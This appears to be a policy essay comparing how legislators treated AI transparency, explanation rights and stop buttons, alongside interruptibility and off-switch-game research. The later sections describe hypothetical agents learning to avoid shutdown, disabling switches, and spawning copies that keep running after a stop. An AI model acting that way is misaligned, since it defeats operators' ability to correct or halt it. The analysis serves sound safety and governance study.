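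Graham Stringer, a Labour member, said at Q64 that he wasn't sure he fully understood "either the questions or the answers", and asked how anyone could be accountable for a system whose reasons they did not know. Cotton-Barratt replied that transparency came in degrees. A system might be transparent to its programmers, to its users or to anyone who wanted to look it up, and their understanding might be coarse or fine-grained. This was the most useful remark on transparency in the 2016 hearings, because applying it would have required the committee to specify who needed to understand a system and in how much detail.

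Stringer then asked about surgery by a learning machine that the patient could not question (Q65). Cotton-Barratt said a lack of transparency "could" limit such uses, which Stringer called "a political answer". When pressed, Cotton-Barratt said that people might accept an opaque system if the statistics showed it was safer, but that this had a drawback, and he supported a push for "meaningful transparency of the decision-making processes" (Q66). The chair, Nicola Blackwood, suggested that most people would never follow the algorithms but might trust a verification process between them and the machine (Q67). Cotton-Barratt called that "another form of transparency", a very broad use of the word, since people can rely on such a process without learning how the machine works.

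On 28 June, Dave Coplin of Microsoft told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that algorithms must be transparent so that a person can inspect the "pattern or rules" behind a result (Q156). The lender's formula would pass that test, but the network would fail because it contains no list of rules to inspect. In the same answer, Coplin compared a British and a North American algorithm for making tea and concluded that consumers needed transparency about who wrote the algorithm, which is disclosure. When Blackwood asked how far Microsoft had got with verification, he said he was not that familiar with the area (Q157).

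The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee covered all this in its October report under the heading "Decision-making transparency", in paragraphs 43 to 46. Paragraph 43 is about AlphaGo and how hard it is to trace its reasoning. Paragraph 44 is about patients, who may want a clear justification from a human before they accept treatment. Paragraph 45 quotes Cotton-Barratt on meaningful transparency and Coplin on visible rules. It also quotes Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, who wanted investigators to be able to inspect the logic behind a disastrous decision.

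The committee quoted its witnesses accurately but treated their different requests as one. It left out Cotton-Barratt's question of who should understand the system, and it made no recommendation on transparency itself. TechCentral.ie's *UK lawmakers to set example on transparency in AI decision making* (2016) still reported that British lawmakers wanted more transparency.

### The right to explanation

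In paragraph 46 the committee claimed more firmly that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply from May 2018, "will create a 'right to explanation'" that people could use after an automated decision about them. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had argued much the same in a widely read paper that summer. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with a paper whose title says that such a right "does not exist" in the regulation.

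Their argument began with Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the regulation allows such a decision, the company must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state their view and contest the outcome. A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, and recitals create no duties. The European Parliament had earlier voted to put that right in the article, but the final text left it in the recital, which suggests that the negotiators did not want it to be binding.

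Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and her colleagues read this as a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decisions about people. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps a person to do something, and that nobody can contest a decision without some idea of the reason for it. In their view, the articles already contained a right to explanation, even though they didn't use that term.

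The EU Court of Justice settled most of this in two credit cases. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a scoring company could have argued that it only supplied a number and someone else made the decision. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment left open what "meaningful information" meant.

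The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had reason to ask why she was refused.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her personal data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). It does not have to give her the algorithm. If it thinks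 the information includes a trade secret, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*).

The judges added that sending someone a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A file of 400,000 parameters would fail for the same reason. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The lender's letter about the missed payment would therefore probably be enough.

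The ruling was closer to Selbst and Powles's view, though the court based the right on the right of access in Article 15 rather than on Article 22. It confirmed what the MPs had written about EU law more than eight years earlier, in 2016. It is less clear how a company can describe the principles it "actually applied" when the model is a network that nobody can interpret. A counterfactual shows how the network responds to a change in the input but not how it arrives at the answer. The court seems willing to accept counterfactuals, which makes the right workable but also means that a company could comply without an interpretable model. The ruling does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

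### The Senate hearing of December 2017

The European right had not yet taken effect when American senators heard about it. The record of the 12 December hearing, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), opens with a proposal from Brian Schatz, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. He said the government should not buy or use AI "if we can't explain what it does", especially where it makes decisions about citizens' lives.

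By contrast, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the senators not to copy Europe's right to explanation or its right to human review, and to put "outcomes over transparency". Asked later for examples of foreign mistakes, he described a company that wanted to lend entirely by AI. He said it couldn't because anyone it refused could appeal to a human, so it would need staff to handle the appeals.

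That is a fair objection to human review, but it barely applies to explanation, since software can run the counterfactual and send the letter. Castro's example also left out American law. Since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons, and American lenders have still adopted automated scoring on a large scale.

Dario Gil of IBM was more supportive of explanations than Castro. He said doctors might have to justify a diagnosis that an AI system had recommended, and the system would then need to supply its reasoning. In his written statement, he predicted that the EU would require this of "all automated decision-making AI systems" from May 2018. That was too broad, because the GDPR covers decisions that significantly affect people, and scholars still disagreed about what it required for those decisions. Despite their disagreement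 about explanations, Gil and Castro both told the senators that Europe had already settled the law.

In his written statement, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used "transparency" to mean disclosing a system's code and data so that outsiders can study it. He thought this useful but limited. Code may contain trade secrets, and data may contain private information. Outside analysts, and even the designers, may struggle to understand a very large system. Even in theory, examining a program beforehand cannot reveal everything it will do with real inputs.

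Felten proposed an approach borrowed from safety engineering. A developer would state which safety, fairness or compliance properties a system has and under what conditions, and support those claims with design reviews, laboratory tests, automated analysis and monitoring. The lender might state, for example, that among applicants with the same repayment history its approval rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points, and show the tests. Someone would have to check the evidence, but the network would not have to be readable or the algorithm public. Eric Horvitz had described a similar idea to another Senate subcommittee a year earlier, when he spoke about specifying a tolerated probability of failure.

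Schatz returned to the subject with the example of a police department that buys a crime-prediction system from a vendor who refuses to show how it works. If the system contained census data that the police could not lawfully use, he asked, "how do we even know?" This black box differs from AlphaGo because the vendor could list the data but chooses not to, so the remedy is disclosure, at least to the police. Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software industry group, said she would address both bias and explainability, but spoke only about bias before time ran out. She later opposed any rule requiring companies to give source code or algorithms to a government agency, saying it would not achieve its purpose and would raise competitive concerns.

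### "Intelligible" AI in the House of Lords

A House of Lords select committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018, after a nine-month inquiry. The Lords noticed what the MPs had missed in 2016, that witnesses were using "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They chose "intelligibility" as the general term and divided it into technical transparency, which means experts can see how a system is put together, perhaps by reading its source code, and explainability, which means the system can give the information and logic behind a particular decision. The committee pointed out that code alone often won't show why a system made a decision, since the decision also depends on the data.

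The Lords committee's two categories were an improvement, but they correspond roughly to access and explanation, and neither covers interpretability as researchers use the term. An expert with the lender's full code and all 400,000 parameters has technical transparency in the committee's sense but may still not understand the network.

The committee thought full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, but wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent ones, even if those were somewhat less accurate. It went further on explanation, recommending that nobody deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean waiting to deploy deep neural networks for such uses. The lender would probably have had to keep its old formula under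 that rule.

When peers debated the report in November 2018, the chair, Lord Clement-Jones, praised the committee's unanimity (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). Ministers, however, had warned in their written reply that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI, and that transparency was sometimes prohibitively difficult to achieve. No UK statute has adopted the rule. The committee had also seen no need for a new AI regulator, as Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* notes, which left existing regulators to decide whether an explanation was satisfactory.

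By the time Parliament was hearing evidence on large language models, some witnesses were asking for transparency in the form of documents. A representative of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that others can download, told a committee that "what is really important in openness is disclosure", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The representative gave the examples of model cards and datasheets, which are short standard documents that describe a model or its training data for researchers, consumers and regulators.

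### What the statutes require

The EU's AI Act uses "transparency" in nearly all of these senses. Recital 27 mentions traceability and explainability, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and informing those who use the system about its limits. The Act then covers these requirements in separate articles.

| Text | Who gets the information | What they get | Kind of transparency |
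|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system | Instructions, accuracy, known limits, help in reading outputs | Mostly disclosure |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People dealing with a chatbot or seeing certain AI-made content | Notice that it is AI | Disclosure, in a thin form |
| AI Act, Article 53 | The EU's AI Office, companies building on the model, and the public | Model documentation and a public summary of training content | Disclosure |
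| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk decisions | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation |
| California, SB 53 | The public and state officials | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Much the same as in California | Disclosure |

Article 13 comes closest to interpretability. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output". Credit scoring is high-risk, so a company selling the network to a bank would have to tell the bank what 14 per cent means, how often such estimates are wrong and for which groups they are less reliable. A loan officer who knows this can interpret the output without knowing how the network produced it. The supplier must also describe any technical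 features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so this may require little of a supplier whose network has none. "Interpret" has therefore changed in meaning, from understanding how a model works, as researchers use the word, to reading its result correctly.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, including the results of their evaluations, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model separate information about its capabilities and limits. None of this requires the provider to understand the model's internal workings. Article 50 requires even less, and a provider could meet its duty to people who talk to a chatbot by having it tell them that it is a chatbot.

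Article 86 of the AI Act contains a right to explanation, which the Parliament added in its 2023 amendments; the Commission's 2021 proposal had no such right. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice, whereas the GDPR's rules are aimed at decisions without real human involvement. Article 86 would therefore cover a bank whose loan officer looks at the 14 per cent figure and then refuses the loan. But the right extends only to the "main elements" of the decision, and it excludes systems for critical infrastructure, including road traffic. It also depends on the same list of high-risk systems whose rules the Digital Omnibus postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027, including for credit applicants.

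California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers whose models exceed a computing threshold, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must generally say what kind of information they removed and why.

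In SB 53, "transparency" means giving the public and the state a developer's own account of what it is doing about accidents and attacks that could kill many people. The law was not meant to explain individual decisions. If a lender used one of the models it covers to decide on loans, a woman who was refused could read everything the developer had published and learn nothing about why.

### How disclosure won in California and New York

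State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 without these duties. The first version protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, the previous September and had asked for advice from a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's final report, published in June 2025, argued that developers held most of the evidence about frontier models and that publishing it would give everyone else evidence to work from. It also recommended independent checks, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

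Wiener rewrote the bill in July to turn much of this into law. According to the committees' analyses, three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. The AI company Anthropic endorsed it in September, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Developers such as Anthropic already published much of what the bill required, so it would add little to their work but would bind competitors that published less.

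The July version required more than disclosure. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own frameworks. The September amendments removed this requirement, and Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month. The veto of Wiener's earlier bill probably explains much of the removal, and an audit duty that would not start until 2030 was easy to give up.

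New York took a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with wording close to California's. They removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and left a law that mainly requires disclosure.

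### Could the law have asked for interpretability?

California's SB 53 does not appear to confuse disclosure with interpretability, whereas paragraphs 43 to 46 of the MPs' report blurred several requests together. SB 53 lists documents, deadlines and penalties, and it never implies that publishing a framework will show how a model works. The academics who advised Newsom included leading computer scientists who knew the difference between disclosure and interpretability.

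They also had good reason not to ask for interpretability, because no developer could have supplied it in full. One common method works roughly as follows. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers rewrite that list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a pattern, and aᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most patterns on any given input. The researchers guess what a pattern stands for from the inputs that activate it, then switch it off and see what changes. If switching off a "missed payment" pattern in the lender's network cut the estimate from 14 to 8 per cent, they would have learned that the pattern had been raising the estimate. But the sum is approximate, and the part it leaves out may also affect the answer. A frontier model may have millions of patterns, which interact across many layers.

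No such method yet gives a complete account of how a frontier model produces its outputs. A 2025 statute that required a full understanding of a model before its release would have amounted to a ban on frontier models. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators who wanted one could have enacted it explicitly.

The limits of interpretability do not explain why California dropped the audits, though. An auditor does not need to understand a model's parameters to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. Felten's 2017 proposal was designed for systems that nobody can fully interpret, and it relied on evidence that someone other than the developer could examine. California kept the requirement that developers publish their claims but dropped the annual check on them. Choosing disclosure over interpretability was reasonable, but giving up the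 audits was a political concession, which New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would reverse.

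## Interruptibility and the stop button

Legislators have mostly treated stopping an AI system as a matter of fitting a switch. Researchers face a harder problem with systems that learn from experience, because these systems can also learn from being stopped. A learning system is interruptible if its operators can stop it repeatedly without it learning to avoid or provoke the interruptions. Interruptibility is different from shutdown capability, which is the technical means of stopping a system, and from shutdown authority, which is a legal power to order a stop. Some American bills address shutdown authority.

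### A robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the example of a warehouse robot to explain the problem. The robot learns by reinforcement, which means it tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward.

The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because it matters more to the owner. But it rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for a trip is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, even on dry days.

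The robot does not need to know what a switch is for this to happen. The same calculation could lead a more capable agent to disable the switch. The robot might also make the opposite error and learn to go out in the rain on purpose, if being carried indoors saved it a slow journey back.

Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as something the world does to it. Let π(a|h) be the probability that the agent takes action a after a history h of actions and observations. Let σ be the interruption policy, which is what the agent does when someone stops it, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The interrupted agent then behaves as follows:

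π′(a|h) = θₜ I(h) σ(a|h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a|h)

I(h) is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the operator has sent a signal. θₜ is the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t when the situation calls for one.

The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and σ, there is some sequence of θₜ rising to 1 for which

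V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

Here the history up to step t comes from the interrupted agent. V(t) is the future reward the agent would collect from that point if nobody interrupted it again, with later rewards counting for less, and V*(t) is what the best possible policy would collect. In other words, interrupt the agent for a long time, then disconnect the button and see whether it does the job as well as any agent could. The robot that has learned to stay indoors fails, because it goes on earning 0.6 when it could earn 1. (A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap disappear.)

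The θₜ term means that the button must sometimes fail while the agent is learning. If someone always stops the agent at the same spot, it never finds out what lies beyond. One schedule that satisfies the proofs is θₜ = 1 − c/ln t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores about 14 per cent of interruptions after a thousand steps and 7 per cent after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration. Regulators would be unlikely to accept a stop button that failed 7 per cent of the time, but designers can set θₜ to 1 once the agent has finished learning.

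### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′ available in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

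Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside and γ is close to 1. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, which is carrying a box, worth 1. It does so even when it is raining and the robot is about to shut down, so going out looks better than sorting, which is worth 0.6. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time that is the shutdown, worth 0, so the target averages 0.5, which is less than the value of sorting, and the robot stays in.

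Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning meets the stronger definition if the agent faces a finite number of situations and keeps trying every action in all of them. Ordinary Sarsa fails even the weaker one. Their counterexample is a small environment where the best policy would earn 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, that policy earns less than 1.75, while staying where nobody interrupts earns 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay there, and remains 0.2 short of the best policy's uninterrupted reward however long it trains. A modified Sarsa fixes this by changing one term, so that when someone interrupts the agent, the algorithm updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced on it.

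Q-learning's good result depends on how the training record shows the interruption. If it lists "shut down" as the robot's action, Q-learning can disregard the interruption. But if someone cuts the power and the record shows that the robot tried to carry a box and got nothing, the average reward for carrying is 0.5, and Q-learning keeps the robot indoors too. Two stop buttons that look the same and work equally fast can therefore have opposite effects on what the robot learns.

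The proofs also leave open whether all algorithms can be made safe so easily. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about policy-search methods, for example, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. Most reinforcement learning on today's language models belongs to this family. The paper does cover one very powerful, idealised agent, which can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Orseau and Armstrong offered it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown, but nobody could build it.

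### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operators had given the agent the correct reward, so the agent had nothing to learn from an interruption. If the reward may be wrong, a press of the button is evidence that the agent was about to make a mistake. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when an agent that treats the press as evidence would not disable its off switch.

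The machine has a plan worth U to a human, and it tries to maximise U without knowing its exact value. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose U is +10 or −8 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. If the machine waits and the human knows the true value, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The machine gains 4 by leaving the switch connected. In general, where p(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan of value U, the gain from waiting is:

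Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the machine's beliefs about U. The table shows how Δ changes with the machine's confidence and the human's error rate, which is the chance that she stops a good plan or allows a bad one.

| Machine's belief about the plan | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of +10 or −8 | 0% | 1 | 5 | 4 |
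| Even chance of +10 or −8 | 10% | 1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Even chance of +10 or −8 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 99% sure of +10 | 0% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.08 |
| 99% sure of +10 | 1% | 9.82 | 9.80 | −0.02 |
| Certain of +10 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Certain of +10 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

If the machine thinks its plan is as likely to be good as bad, it should wait for anyone who errs less than about 44 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent confident in the plan, it should act without waiting for anyone who errs more than about once in 125 decisions, which would rule out most people. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing from waiting, even for a human who never errs. If the human errs 50 per cent of the time, pressing the switch gives the machine no information about the quality of the plan.

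Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, if the human always chooses correctly, the machine's gain from waiting is never negative, and is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. For humans who err, they used a model in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. They accepted that a machine should not always defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

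The result has weaknesses. A designer cannot just make the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless. The model also makes the human's choice the machine's only source of information about the plan. If the machine could learn about the plan another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised the original's assumptions about beliefs and errors as "typically not realistic" and extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs or errors. The machine's choice still depends on how far it trusts the human.

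The two approaches differ on what a machine should learn when someone stops it. The warehouse robot should learn nothing about carrying boxes from a shutdown in the rain, but it should learn a great deal if the operator stops it because it is about to crush someone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reasonably called the two sets of results complementary, but a designer still has to decide which kind of stop has just occurred, as would a legislator who wanted to require interruptibility.

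### The "kill switch" in the Commons report

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the research on 1 June 2016 in *New paper safely interruptible agents*. MIRI described it as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of designing agents that accept correction. Newspapers called the research "Google's big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extended the idea to groups of agents, called that description misleading because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge".

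The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry was under way at the time, and its members had unusually good access to people who could have explained the work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, from Armstrong's institute, had given evidence on 24 May. On 6 June three members visited Google DeepMind, Orseau's employer, and questioned two of its founders. The committee's note of the visit lists safety among the topics, with "safe exploration" as its example, but does not mention interruption.

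Two days after the visit, the BBC ran a story headlined "Google developing kill switch for AI". The committee cited only this story when it described the work in paragraph 42 of its October report. It wrote that DeepMind was reportedly working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly "without [the system] learning how to avoid or manipulate these interventions".

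The label is wrong, but the words after it are a good short definition of interruptibility. The paragraph also makes the work sound like a product under development, when it was a set of proofs about certain algorithms. Still, a careful reader could have learned the main point from it, so the report kept the concept's meaning largely intact.

The report ends with eight numbered conclusions and recommendations, none of which mentions a kill switch, interruption or any other way of stopping a system. The fourth includes "safety" in a list of issues to monitor. Under the fifth, the proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence would advise on any regulation needed to limit AI's progression, which might have led someone back to the subject. The report's paragraph on the subject appears under "Verification and validation" as an example of progress by researchers, and members who read it that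 way had no reason to recommend anything.

### Kill switches and reversibility in the European Parliament

Four months later, the European Parliament explicitly asked for kill switches. The annex to its robotics resolution of February 2017 ends with a "licence" for designers and another for users. Under the fourth of the thirteen points in the designers' licence, designers should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". The point does not mention learning, so a designer could satisfy it by fitting a stop button even if the robot had learned to keep people from pressing it.

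The annex also contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, which calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". The code describes a robot with a model of which of its actions it can reverse and how, so that users can undo a mistake and return to an earlier good state. This goes beyond stopping, since halting a robot after it has deleted the wrong files does not restore them. The code is voluntary, the resolution was not binding, and the Parliament asked the Commission only to take the annex into account when proposing laws.

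It is hard to find out who suggested the kill switches. The resolution credits the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit with helping to draw up the annex, and cites a study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems that the unit managed. The Legal Affairs Committee had set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, with members from three other committees. According to the explanatory statement to the committee's report, the group consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds", but the statement does not name them. The report contained the kill-switch line that the full Parliament later adopted word for word.

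Orseau and Armstrong's paper is an unlikely source of the line. The committee's draft report dates from May 2016, before MIRI announced the paper, although a member could have added the line afterwards. Ordinary machine safety is at least as plausible a source, since European law had required emergency stops on industrial machinery for decades. The committee's report doesn't show that anyone explained interruptibility to its members, so it would be unfair to say they ignored it.

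### From the expert group to Article 14

The stop button reached binding law by a clearer route. In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose members came from universities, companies and civil society, published ethics guidelines that listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. In a checklist for developers, the group asked whether they had provided a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely where needed, and whether the procedure ended the whole process, ended part of it or handed control to a person. A Commission white paper of February 2020 gave the example of a stop button in a driverless car.

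The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included an article on human oversight, Article 14, that would have required providers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. In 2023 the Parliament voted to add that the system must come to a halt in a safe state, except where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance. The final Act kept the safe-state requirement but dropped the exception.

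Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard, override or "reverse" it. The ability to reverse output preserves a little of the Parliament's idea of reversibility, but it doesn't extend to everything the system has done in the world.

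In terms of the off-switch game, these duties concern the human player. An overseer who knows about automation bias and can read the output will make fewer mistakes, so the machine has more reason to defer to her. Article 14 does not address the machine itself, for example its level of confidence in its own plans or how it updates its estimates when she stops it.

### Stopping a surgical robot

Suppose a surgical robot is stitching an artery when the surgeon sees something wrong and presses stop. If the motors simply lose power, the arm may go slack with a needle in the vessel wall, or release a clamp and let the patient bleed. A safe halt might mean holding the clamp, keeping the needle still and passing control to the surgeon. Once the needle is out, it might mean withdrawing the arm. The robot therefore needs a different stopping procedure for each stage of the operation, which is why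 requiring a "safe state" improves on the Parliament's kill switch.

Orseau and Armstrong call the stopping procedure the interruption policy (σ in the formula above) and leave it to the designer. European law therefore requires something that the mathematics takes as given. An agent can even meet the technical definition of interruptibility and still choose a method that is unsafe to interrupt. For example, the robot might be able to join the artery by a fast method, which takes ten minutes but includes four in which any halt would cause bleeding, or by a slow one, which takes twelve minutes and is safe to stop throughout. An agent that is interruptible in the technical sense acts as if nobody will ever stop it again, so it will choose the fast method if its reward favours speed, even though a surgeon who might need the stop button would want the slow one.

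Orseau and Armstrong noticed a version of this difficulty. If an agent knows that an interruption is coming, say every night at two, people want it to prepare for the interruption as well as not resist it. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need "a completely different solution". The surgical robot's manufacturer could write the safe-to-stop condition into the reward or forbid the fast method. Fitting a button does neither, but a provider that took "safe state" seriously would have to do something similar.

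The button also cannot undo a cut. The robot would do better to propose an irreversible step and wait for the surgeon's decision, as in the off-switch game, than to rely on the surgeon's reaction time. Article 14 permits that design but does not require it.

The article also will not cover every surgical robot on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2028. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then can keep selling new units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Medical device law, which has its own safety requirements, applies throughout.

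### Stopping an agent that has copies

An employer uses an AI agent to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use under the Act. To get through 6,000 applications overnight, the agent starts three copies of itself on rented servers. In the morning, a manager sees that it has rejected everyone over fifty and presses stop. The original agent halts, but the copies keep rejecting people.

Article 14 refers to interrupting "the system", and the sensible reading is that this includes the agent's copies. On that reading, a provider whose button stops only one of four processes has failed to comply. The reading is harder to apply if the agent has started a copy under another company's account, which the provider's software cannot access. Article 14 does not require anyone to track copies or to prevent an agent from making them. It also covers only high-risk systems, so an agent used to write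 software may not be covered at all.

A stop button can fail even if the agent doesn't resist it. Companies often set up servers to restart any program that stops unexpectedly, so a stopped agent could be running again within seconds unless the stop is marked as deliberate. A provider can fix this by having the button signal the service that launches the agents, and by giving each copy permission to run for only a few minutes at a time. The manager would then stop all four copies by refusing to renew their permission.

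Learning makes the problem harder because copies may share what they learn. If the provider pools the records of all its agents and retrains them together, interrupting one agent can change the behaviour of thousands that nobody has ever stopped. A safeguard has to work where the records are pooled, rather than at the stop button.

### What an inspector can check

A warehouse robot could have a stop button that works every time and still have learned to arrange its work so that nobody has a reason to press it. An inspector who pressed the button 300 times without a failure could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in a hundred presses, and the robot would pass. The research on interruptibility considered whether a system learns to avoid being stopped, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a means of stopping the system without requiring a check on whether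 the system has learned to work around it.

A lawyer could answer that the article requires people to be "able" to interrupt the system, and that they are not able to if it disables the button or hides the information that would make them press it. This argument is reasonable and would probably succeed against a system that had cut its own stop signal. It is weaker against the robot that stays indoors, because that robot carries fewer boxes but its operator can still stop it at any moment.

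The better defence of Article 14 is that the law should require things that people can check. An inspector can find a button, press it, time the halt and judge whether the resulting state is safe. Nobody can check safe interruptibility this way, because its definition covers every possible rule for interrupting the agent and describes what happens as time goes to infinity. A proof can establish it for Q-learning, but no such proof exists for the large neural networks that companies sell. If legislators had written the definition into the Act, providers would have had to ignore it or stop selling.

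Many high-risk systems also stop learning before they are sold. A surgical robot with fixed parameters cannot learn to avoid the surgeon's stop button during an operation. It can learn this only in training, or later if the manufacturer retrains it on records that include surgeons stopping it. If a system doesn't learn this in either way, a reliable button that halts it safely may be all the interruptibility it needs.

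For the others, the manufacturer can run a test that is more rigorous than pressing the button but less rigorous than a mathematical proof. It trains two versions of the system in the same way, except that people interrupt only one, then disconnects the button from both and compares what they do. If the uninterrupted robot goes outside on 190 dry days out of 200 and the interrupted one on 12, the interruptions have changed what the second robot learned. The test covers only one pattern of interruptions and needs a second training run. That run would be cheap for a warehouse robot and very expensive for a large language model, though repeating only the last stage of training would cost less.

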